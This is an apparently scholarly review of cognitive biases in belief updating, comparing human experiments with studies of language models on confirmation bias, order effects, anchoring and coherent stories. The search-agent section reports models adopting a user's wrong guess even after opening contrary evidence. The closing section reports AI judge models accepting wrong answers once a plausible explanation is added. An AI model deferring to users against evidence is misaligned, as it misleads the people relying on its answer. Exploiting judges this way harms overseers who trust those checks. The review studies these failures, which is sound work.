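The model has to work out how each new result affects its conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with rules that hold unless something overrides them. A model might read that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool, and conclude that the Zibber is made of titanium. Then it learns that the Zibber is an exception. The words are invented so that the model can't answer from memory, and a program computes the correct answer ("yes", "no" or "unknown") after every new fact.

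The bias measure is the model's accuracy after a supporting fact minus its accuracy after a weakening one, counting only turns where the model's previous answer was "yes". Sadhu and colleagues calculated it on two tasks for nine models, one of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning. One task uses chains of default rules like the one about tools. In the other, properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them.

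The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, although one of the 17 gaps was a negligible 0.008. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 0.94 on default rules, because it gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the weakening facts. Its gap on the family trees was 0.25.

Confirmation bias could explain these gaps, but so could inertia. A model that always repeats its last answer gets every supporting fact right and every weakening fact wrong, which gives the maximum gap of 1. Measuring how often a model abandons a mistaken "no" would help distinguish the two explanations.

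On default rules, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labeled 95% of the weakening facts correctly, but its yes-or-no answer was right for only 20% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. The wrong answers seem to come from failing to apply the facts rather than from misreading them.

However, the models normally gave their verdict before they labelled the fact. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognizing weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%, and three of the other four models they report also got worse. Most models' verdicts got worse too. A correct label may therefore depend on the model having just worked through the question, so it isn't good evidence that the model understood the fact before it gave its verdict.

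### Searching for evidence

A model that searches for its own evidence may never find the document containing a counterargument, may see its title and not open it, or may read it and still keep the wrong answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) separated these failures by testing ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of one or two sentences. The models had a keyword search tool that returned up to three titles with short snippets, and a second tool that opened a document in full.

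In one experiment, models had to identify who wrote a certain work. Three documents supported the right author and three supported the wrong one. The user either asked only the question or also gave a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. The table shows the six models that became less accurate when the user added a guess. The middle columns show how much less often these models then found or opened a document supporting the right author. The last column shows how often models that had opened such a document still answered with the author from the user's guess, first in trials without the guess and then in trials with it.

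| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found less often (points) | Opened less often (points) | Wrong candidate after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |

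The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna included the name of the user's candidate in 79% of its searches, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. The effect might be smaller with a search engine that matches meaning. Qwen3-Next usually found the documents but opened them less often. Three other models read the counter-evidence about as often as before but still followed the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, and too many of Claude Fable 5's responses were missing to judge.

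The loss may reflect deference to the user who supplied the guess rather than attachment to a hypothesis. In another condition, each model stated its own hypothesis before searching. This had no reliable effect on accuracy except in GLM-5, which became 9.5 points more accurate. A model has little basis for keeping a guess about a fictional author, so the result may not apply to familiar subjects. Still, it is evidence that stating a hypothesis is not enough to entrench it.

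Telling models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped most where they had failed to find that evidence. It raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points and Luna's by 30. GLM-5 also gained 30 points but opened little additional counter-evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how the model judged what it read. MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

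A record of unproductive searches can also keep a model from changing direction. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten such searches and checked whether the models then switched to a more productive line. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial when it had no record, in 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the record of unproductive ones. For seven other models, the unproductive record reduced switching by only 4 to 17 percentage points compared with the irrelevant one. Attributing the unproductive searches to someone else made no detectable difference. In the experiments on visible earlier answers, by contrast, a model's attachment to an answer disappeared once researchers attributed it to another model. The results may differ because a search log, unlike an answer, contains no conclusion.

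Xiao and Yu also tested whether the order of the documents affects the answer. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and only the order of the two supporting documents changed. Putting the one for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by between 8 points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax. When they instead put all the evidence in the prompt in full, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect, of 7.5 points.

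The two conditions differ in more than whether the model searches, so searching itself may not be what makes models favour what they see first. The full set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A searching model had three tool calls, enough to run one search and open two documents, so it could easily end up with one document on each side. If it then had to name someone, it could break the tie by the order in which it read them.

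The errors also had different sources. When Claude Opus 5 saw the wrong document first, it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 where it did. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

### What extended reasoning changes

Qwen3-32B offers the cleanest comparison available because it can answer with or without extended reasoning and was used in both the number game and the tests with invented words.

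| Measure for Qwen3-32B | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules found | 33% | 41% |
| Tests against its guess, per test that fits it | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gap after weakening facts, default rules | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Gap after weakening facts, family trees | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the failure to revise an answer, but it made the model's choice of tests more one-sided. In the number game, the two smaller Qwen3 models also found more rules with extended reasoning, while making fewer attempts to refute their guesses. They probably made better use of each test result.

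Reasoning doesn't always help models revise, either. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and it had almost no gap on family trees, but its gap on default rules was 0.67, as large as that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically for long reasoning, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others on the Martingale Score. He et al. note that they did not study such models systematically.

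### Wrong answers and wrong confidence

Most of these experiments record which answer a model gave but not how sure it was, so they don't show a loss of confidence that is too small to change the answer. A model whose confidence drops from 95% to 60% still answers "yes", and so does one whose confidence hasn't moved. In the search experiment, a model that has read one document on each side can reasonably name the first candidate if it also says it is only 50% sure. A model can also keep the right answer and become far too sure of it. Xiao and Yu asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, but their main results concern only the answers.

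Sadhu and colleagues measured confidence in one task, a branching version of the family trees, as the probability each model gave to the correct label. Some new facts concerned the category in question, and others concerned only a neighbouring branch, which should make no difference. In seven of the nine set-ups they measured, confidence moved at least as much after irrelevant facts as after relevant ones, at one or both levels of difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, switching to a wrong answer after 36% of the irrelevant facts on the easier trees.

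Five set-ups gave the correct answer less probability the further even a relevant fact was from the category in question. For Gemma 4 31B, that probability fell by about 6 percentage points per step along the tree. For GPT-5.1 it did not fall, and the model's confidence moved about 30% more after relevant facts than after irrelevant ones, the best ratio of all the set-ups. GPT-5.1 also almost never changed a "yes" answer on default rules, so a model's reluctance to change its answer in one task does little to predict how its confidence responds to evidence in another.

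## How the order of evidence and early numbers change the verdict

By Bayes' rule, an investigator should end up equally sure of a leak whether they read the pressure report or the maintenance log first, but the order often affects how sure people are. Explanations usually start with the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992).

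### The belief-adjustment model

The model assumes that a person holds one current belief, treats it as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(xₖ) − R)

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, from 0 to 1, s(xₖ) is the person's rating of the item, and R is the reference point for that rating. When people judge whether an item supports or opposes a claim, ratings run from −1 to 1 and R is 0. The weight wₖ depends on how much room the belief has to move. For an item against the claim, wₖ is α × Sₖ₋₁, so the same objection lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. For an item in favour, it is β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁). The parameters α and β are the person's sensitivity to opposing and supporting items.

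Suppose α and β are both 1, and the investigator starts at 50%. The maintenance log is rated +0.6, and an inspection report that found the valve in good condition is rated −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Log, then inspection | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 80% | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 32% |
| Inspection, then log | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 20% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 68% |

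The same two documents lead to opposite verdicts depending on their order, and the verdict follows the later one, which is a recency effect. If the first steps, to 80% in one order and 20% in the other, are right, the documents are worth +6 and −6 decibans, and a Bayesian would finish at 50% in either order. Two documents on the same side produce no order effect in this version of the model, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the same endpoint.

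People can also judge how probable an item makes the claim on its own, and compare that with what they already believe. R is then their existing belief, Sₖ₋₁, and evidence in favour of a claim can lower belief in it. Someone who is 80% sure and reads a document that on its own makes the claim 60% probable drops to 0.80 + 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.80) = 64%. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

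Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own to work out when each order effect appears. In short tasks, asking for a judgement after every item tends to produce recency, as in the table. If people judge only at the end and the items are simple, they tend to anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest, which is usually too small and so produces primacy. If the items are complex, people adjust after each one, which produces recency even when they answer only at the end. In long tasks, attention to new items fades and primacy becomes more likely, whether people judge after every item or only at the end.

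### The same trial in two orders

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges in historical criminal trials. They took the trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each into pieces of evidence. Each model received the evidence over three rounds and chose to convict or acquit after each round. The prosecution order began with the pieces most favourable to conviction, and the defence order was the exact reverse.

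In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of trials in the prosecution order and 21.9% in the defence order, although it was told to follow Bayes' rule. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 46.9% and 31.2%. After one round, the two versions of the trial have presented different evidence, so these gaps don't measure the effect of order. Only the last round compares the same evidence in two orders. Cheng and colleagues conclude that every model violated order invariance and convicted more often in the prosecution order, but they show the later rounds only as curves and don't state the size of the final difference.

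When strong evidence came first and weak evidence followed, conviction rates fell sharply. This looks more like the weak evidence effect than primacy, which is the researchers' explanation. They argue that the models discount weak later evidence that contradicts an earlier commitment, but a model that did so would have kept convicting. The fall may also be partly a correct response, since the last pieces in the prosecution order are the ones most favourable to the defendant.

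Conviction rates can also make a small change in belief look large. In the bigger models, the conviction rate rose steeply once the stated probability of guilt passed a threshold, so a shift of a few points near that threshold could reverse many verdicts.

The evidence ratings that determined the order came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers' ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence. However, the crowdworkers started from Gemini's ratings and adjusted them, which probably anchored their own ratings to Gemini's.

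### Informative points early or late

Numerical data make it easier to hold the evidence fixed. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its height elsewhere. They then revealed more points one at a time, in random order or from most to least informative or the reverse. They ranked the points by how much each would reduce the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves.

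The measure was token-based confidence, averaged over the digits of each prediction, and the models answered without reasoning first. Confidence fell at first and then recovered, reaching its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident in their initial guess for longer. The order could also change the language models' final state, unlike that of the Gaussian process.

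That final difference is a real order effect. The dip is weaker evidence of a fault. Lei and Cooper argue that new points can only rule curves out, so a fall in confidence must come from the model revising its beliefs. But ruling out the favourite can rightly lower confidence in the best remaining guess, as it did with the four cities in the guessing game. The Gaussian process also could not have shown such a dip, because with fixed settings its uncertainty depends on where the points lie along the horizontal axis, not on their heights.

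In two further orders, the researchers inserted a point that contradicted the rest, midway in one and late in the other. Accuracy dropped abruptly in both, and recovery was weakest after the late contradiction. This suggests a recency effect, although the contradictory point may have differed between the two orders.

The models' own early numbers also affected their later predictions. When they predicted all the missing points in one reply, so that each prediction could build on the last, the curves were more coherent but less faithful to the original data. Warning the models that many curves would fit made the predictions they made separately more varied, especially where the data constrained the curve less. The warning had much less effect on predictions made in a single reply.

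### Specialists in a different sequence

Early evidence in a medical file often comes with someone's opinion. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with GPT-4o playing a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. The invented patient was a seven-year-old girl who suddenly developed severe obsessive behaviour after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections can cause such symptoms, and the simulated specialists began with different views. The neurologist was the most sceptical and the rheumatologist the most open to the idea.

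Each simulation had 16 appointments. The paediatrician saw the girl at the start, between specialists and at the end, and all the doctors wrote in a shared medical record. The researchers ran each of the six possible orders of the three specialists three times. After every appointment, they scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the doctor believed the cause was infectious.

Scores ranged from about 3 to 8 and generally rose as the file grew. When paediatricians had seen only one specialist's notes, their belief rose significantly only if that specialist was the rheumatologist. When they had seen two specialists' notes, it was lower if neither was the rheumatologist. As in the courtroom, these comparisons are between people who had seen different evidence.

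Rheumatologists gave higher scores when the neurologist had seen the girl first than when the psychiatrist had, which is better evidence of an order effect. The neurologist was the most sceptical doctor, so the rheumatologists weren't simply adopting the first opinion. One possible reason is that the evidence varied. The record included a test result only if a doctor had ordered the test, and the conversations were unscripted, so a different order of doctors could produce a different record. The study also covers only one case and 18 simulations.

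Moore and colleagues report that early notes in the record shaped later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and that hiding those notes weakened the effect, but they don't say how large it was. The wording of the question had a more visible effect. When the researchers asked the paediatrician to choose between "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", it was still sceptical at the tenth appointment. When they asked it to list likely diagnoses and then pick the most likely one, it named a syndrome linked to infection by the second appointment. This supports the separate-report account, since the stated belief depended on the form of the answer as well as on the record.

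### Numbers that are not evidence

Unlike an order effect, which gives real evidence the wrong weight, anchoring gives weight to an irrelevant number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured anchoring with 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number too low or too high to be the answer. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The model chose from nine options, and the researchers averaged the options, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

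The table shows how far that average moved, as a share of the range of options. The last column gives the percentage of questions where the low number lowered the average and the high number raised it.

| Model | Low number | High number | Both as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, raw | −0.112 | +0.134 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | −0.141 | +0.202 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | −0.035 | +0.042 | 85% |
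| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | −0.063 | +0.023 | 58% |

In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the two anchors were 15 and 49. Over that 34-day range, a shift of 0.202 would be almost seven days, and a shift of 0.023 would be less than one day. Training as an assistant made anchoring less consistent from question to question. But in Qwen it also made the average shift larger, so the assistant's answers must have shifted a lot on some questions. With two options instead of nine, the Qwen assistant's answers moved away from the anchor on average, so the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the format.

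Inside each model, the low and high numbers acted largely through the same connections. About two thirds of the connections that mattered most for one number were also among the most important for the other. Assistant training changed which connections mattered most, and a small set identified before that training sometimes worked poorly afterward.

Owusu and Feldman studied the role of confidence in an earlier paper, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (ACL 2026). As Owusu and colleagues summarize it, models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A slot-machine number should have no effect at any level of confidence. But a model that resists one may simply favour its answer too strongly to be moved, so resistance doesn't show that the model has recognized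 the number as irrelevant.

Studies disagree on whether larger models and reasoning reduce anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. Huang and colleagues tested eleven models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the number.

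Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. A buyer can learn something from a seller's opening price about what the seller will accept, so moving toward it is not entirely a mistake. To separate reasonable movement from error, Jhang designed a test that presents the same number once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A model that follows evidence should ignore the random number but may reasonably move toward the sourced one, unless it already knows the answer. Lou and Sun also tested reasoning requested in a prompt, which differs from training a model to reason at length.

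### Whether order effects are unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) claims that no amount of training can remove order effects, because they follow from how language models process text. Most language models use causal masking, which means the calculation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The earlier a token appears, the more tokens there are whose processing it can influence.

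They measure this advantage by adding up the attention each token receives, where attention is the weight the model gives to one token when it processes another. Suppose a single layer processes three tokens and attention spreads evenly. The second token splits its attention between itself and the first, and the third splits its attention among all three. The first token then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33.

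The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one later position gives some attention to an earlier one.
- No position attends to a later one.
- The output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

From these, Wu and colleagues conclude that there is some input x, some reordering x′ of it and some output y for which

|P(y | x) − P(y | x′)| > 0.

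This is true but weak. The third assumption is already that position matters, which is nearly the conclusion. The theorem allows any reordering of tokens, so a model that handles English word order would satisfy it by treating "dog bites man" differently from "man bites dog". It sets no minimum size for the difference, so a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. It also uses the absolute difference, which has no direction, so recency would satisfy it as well as primacy.

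The argument for primacy relies on earlier positions always receiving more total attention. This is true when attention is spread evenly, but it doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. For example, if the second and third tokens both put all their attention on the second, the second receives more than the first.

According to a related theorem, an earlier anchor always leaves some information in the answer. For a typical model with 32 layers, Wu and colleagues put this at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) or more, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate. It can't be a general minimum, because an answer chosen from nine options can carry at most 2.2 nats. An answer can also contain information about the anchor without moving toward it.

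Their third result is about how much computation it takes to remove the effect of order. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order would remove it, but ten documents have 3,628,800 orders. Averaging over a random sample of k orders leaves an error of about C/√k, where C is the standard deviation of the answers across orders. If reordering typically moves a model's probability by 5 percentage points, 25 random orders bring the error down to about 1 point. Perfect order invariance is therefore impractical by this method, but a good approximation is feasible. A model that counts the coin tosses in its context and answers from the total will also give the same answer in any order, provided it counts correctly, and causal masking doesn't prevent that.

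The group also tested twelve models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period and found that an irrelevant number had more influence the earlier it came in an eight-sentence text. They also ran an experiment with 289 people, who saw an anchor either before or after some background information. Their estimates were closer to the anchor when it came first. This supports primacy, since a recency effect would have given the anchor more influence when it came last.

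Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the effect calculated from the averages and spreads they give for the two groups is about 0.79, which is above that range. Their results therefore agree with the theory on the direction of the effect, but not on its size.

### When early evidence wins and when late evidence does

Hogarth and Einhorn's conditions can't be applied directly to language models, because a person who gives a judgement after each document has to rely on a remembered belief, while a model can draw on the whole file every time. Asking a model for running judgements therefore needn't produce recency. It may even produce primacy if those judgements stay in the context, since the model could then base later verdicts partly on its first one, which reflects only early evidence.

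Early material seems to influence a model's verdict most when it affects what the model reads next or writes down for later use, which fits the self-conditioning account. Order made little difference when models received all the results at once in EDB-Bio, but much more when they had to search for documents themselves. The notes in the simulated medical record are another, less controlled example. Irrelevant numbers are an exception, since they can move an answer without affecting what the model reads or writes first.

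The signs of recency come from cases where contrary or weaker evidence arrives after a strong belief has formed, such as the late contradictory point in the curve experiment and the fall in convictions after weak evidence. The belief-adjustment model predicts its largest drops in such cases. But recency in stated confidence is still poorly established, because the curve experiment measured token-based confidence and the courtroom result has other explanations. A clean test would vary the order of the documents in one file, whether the model gives a probability after each document or only at the end, and whether it can see its earlier answers.

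## Coherent stories: people and models compared

A reader can also find a file convincing because its parts fit together. Suppose an investigator reads that the valve was old, that it began to drip in March, that nobody replaced it and that the tank was half empty by April. Each event leads to the next, so a leak seems the obvious explanation. If the same dated facts were scattered across a parts list, a complaint, a budget and an invoice, they would be equally strong evidence but might convince the investigator less. Psychologists have found this effect and several related ones in people. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same tendencies, but a model that gives the same answers as people may reach them in a different way.

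### Jurors and the story model

Jurors may hear days of evidence, out of chronological order and with gaps, from witnesses who each saw only part of what happened. Pennington and Hastie (1987) propose in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that jurors build a causal story from the evidence and base their verdict on that story instead of on the evidence itself. In the belief-adjustment model, by contrast, people adjust a single running belief with each new item of evidence.

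According to the story model, a juror builds a story of what set events off, what the people involved wanted, what they did and what resulted, filling the gaps with general knowledge of how people behave. The judge's instructions give the possible verdicts and the requirements for each, such as intent. The juror looks for the verdict that fits the story, and should acquit if the fit leaves a reasonable doubt. The juror is more confident when the story is coherent (complete, consistent and plausible) and fits the verdict well, and less confident when a rival story is also coherent.

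In earlier interviews, Pennington and Hastie had found that people who chose different verdicts told different stories about the same evidence. But they might have decided first and then made up a story to justify the decision. To test whether the story affects the verdict, the researchers had to change how easy it was to build a story.

In the experiment, 130 students acting as jurors listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution and 50 defence statements. They chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, as in the original trial. The prosecution always went first. The table shows the percentage of students who convicted.

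| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every group heard the same hundred statements, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. Presenting one side's evidence in story order shifted the conviction rate in that side's favor by 15 to 32 percentage points.

Jurors may have had a good reason for part of this shift. If some statements don't say when things happened, chronological order supplies that information and witness order may not. The timing can matter because a claim of self-defence can depend on who attacked first.

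The students were most confident when both sides' evidence was in story order, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, but they take it as further support for their view that the strength of the rival story matters. The result is hard to reconcile with their theory, though, because under that theory two coherent stories should make a juror less sure. A simpler explanation is that people feel surer of any conclusion they draw from evidence that is easy to follow.

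In later experiments by the same pair, the story model fit people best when they gave one verdict at the end. When they gave a judgement after each block of evidence, they adjusted their beliefs more as if keeping a running total.

### When the verdict changes the evidence

In the story model, evidence shapes the story and the story shapes the verdict. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) found that the verdict also influences how people judge the evidence. They gave people a libel case in which a company sued an investor over a message he posted on an internet bulletin board. The case raised several separate questions, such as whether the message caused the company's collapse and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

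Participants had already given their opinions on these points in unrelated short examples, where their answers to one question barely predicted their answers to another. By the time they reached a verdict for the investor or the company, their answers had shifted and tended to favour that side on nearly every point. Participants disagreed on the verdict, but those on both sides were highly confident. When the experimenters changed what participants learned about the investor's character, opinions also shifted on points unrelated to his character.

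Holyoak and Simon explain this with a network in which each belief supports or opposes others. Activation spreads in both directions along the links, so a conclusion also strengthens the arguments for it. This continues until the network settles into a state where the beliefs largely agree.

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that a valve leaked, and a witness says that it did. The witness is equally likely to be reliable (always right) or guessing (right half the time). The witness would therefore say this with probability 0.75 if the valve leaked and 0.25 if it didn't. This is a Bayes factor of 3, which raises the investigator's confidence in the leak to 92%. The probability that the witness is reliable also rises, from 50% to 62%, because the investigator already thought the statement was probably true.

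The investigator would be wrong to re-evaluate the same statement using the updated estimate of the witness's reliability. With that estimate at 62%, the statement's Bayes factor becomes 4.2, and confidence in the leak rises from 92% to 94%. Another round would raise it further. This counts the same evidence twice, because the investigator uses the conclusion as evidence that the witness is reliable, then uses the witness as fresh evidence for the conclusion.

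### Longer files and fuller stories

Stuart Oskamp (1965) tested whether people who read more of a case file become more accurate as well as more confident. His 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, most of them graduate students. They read about a real patient in four stages and, after each stage, answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would average 20% correct.

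| Stage | New material | Accuracy | Average confidence | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short description | 26.0% | 33.2% | |
| 2 | Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| 3 | School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| 4 | Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points. Converted to odds, the average confidence rose by about 3.5 decibans and the average accuracy by 0.4. The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage, as one would expect if they were fitting new material to an impression they had already formed.

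Oskamp's experiment doesn't show that the coherence of the picture caused the rise in confidence. The judges had also read more, answered the same questions several times and perhaps assumed that a longer file must be more informative. The experiment also used only one patient. Still, its result is a reason not to take a rise in confidence as a sign that someone has learned something useful.

One explanation comes from Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and weight is how much one should rely on it, such as how credible the letter's writer is. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarizes their finding that people pay attention to strength and too little to weight. This makes them overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and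 underconfident when weaker evidence has a lot.

A coin example shows how the two should combine. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both rates are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Five heads in five tosses and eleven heads in seventeen both leave a difference of five, so the probability that the rate is 60% should be 1.5⁵/(1.5⁵ + 1), or 88%, in either case. People tend to be too sure after the small, extreme sample and not sure enough after the large, mixed one.

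The same bias can explain two seemingly conflicting results. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards found that people update too little, but he gave them large samples of moderate strength. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that researchers trust small studies too much, but those studies had fairly strong effects. Griffin and Tversky also asked people to predict their own choices in a game and those of a stranger they had met briefly. People were overconfident about the stranger and slightly underconfident about themselves, which fits the idea that a vivid impression of a stranger has strength without much weight.

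A story can also become more convincing when someone adds a detail that makes it less likely to be true. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option describes only some of the cases in the first, so it can't be more probable:

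P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

Yet 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the choice reasonable. When the option said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error, so misreading probably explains only part of the effect.

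The effect also occurs without a character sketch. Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a break. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

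People can favour longer explanations for better reasons too. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people on rules that a computer had learned from data. People showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they somewhat preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy. But the rules have the form "if A and B, then C", and the extra condition B can make C more probable. Preferring the longer rule is an error only if B is irrelevant to C.

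### What researchers have tested in models

Models can reproduce such results without reasoning as people do. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it made the same choice as most people. But the puzzle is so well known that both the question and the usual answer were probably in its training text. To show that the model's choice has the same cause as people's, a researcher has to change something that matters according to the explanation of people's choice and see whether the model's answer changes too.

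*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the nearest counterpart to the jury experiment. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputable criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models played jurors with different political views and chose a charge or "not guilty", both with and without a statement from the defendant. In these statements of about fifteen sentences, the defendant offered a justification, expressed remorse or asked for sympathy. An expert had rated the seriousness of every charge on a scale from 0 to 15.

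The verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The average verdict became harsher with the statement in fifteen models and more lenient in five. The largest average changes were 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3 and 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash. On the story model, the defendant's statement might help the defence by supplying a rival story, but it can also contain admissions. In one case, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says she reacted when he came at her with a bottle, so the jurors learn both that she stabbed him and why.

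Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to evidence that most human jurors decide early and stick to their first impression. The outcomes are similar, but the experiment doesn't show that the causes are. To show that a model sticks to a first impression, an experimenter would have to let it form one before giving it the statement. Wu instead compares verdicts on two versions of a case, which can match simply because the statement made no difference. The main measure is also the severity of the verdict, not the juror's confidence, so a statement that made a juror much less sure of the same charge would count as having no effect.

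The Old Bailey trials in the previous section don't test the story model either, because Cheng and colleagues ordered the evidence by how strongly it favoured conviction, not by when the events happened.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how sure a model is. The researchers gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The models rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", which is a coarse form of stated confidence. The researchers then added an explanation supporting the same answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, and left the image unchanged. The table gives averages for the 14 models on 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

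| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judge models accept more right answers and more wrong ones, without clearly changing how well they told the two apart. On average, the explanations therefore acted like evidence for an answer without carrying information about whether it was correct. The judges accepted too many answers even without an explanation. The rates in the table imply that they accepted about 66%, although only 47% were right, and that a plain explanation raised this to about 78%. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer with a plausible explanation in 36% to 39% of cases.

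Extra text alone doesn't cause the effect. Generic explanations with no details about the image made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and explanations taken from another item made them much more likely to. Across 41 persuasion techniques, arguments that other models rated as more rhetorical weren't more misleading either.

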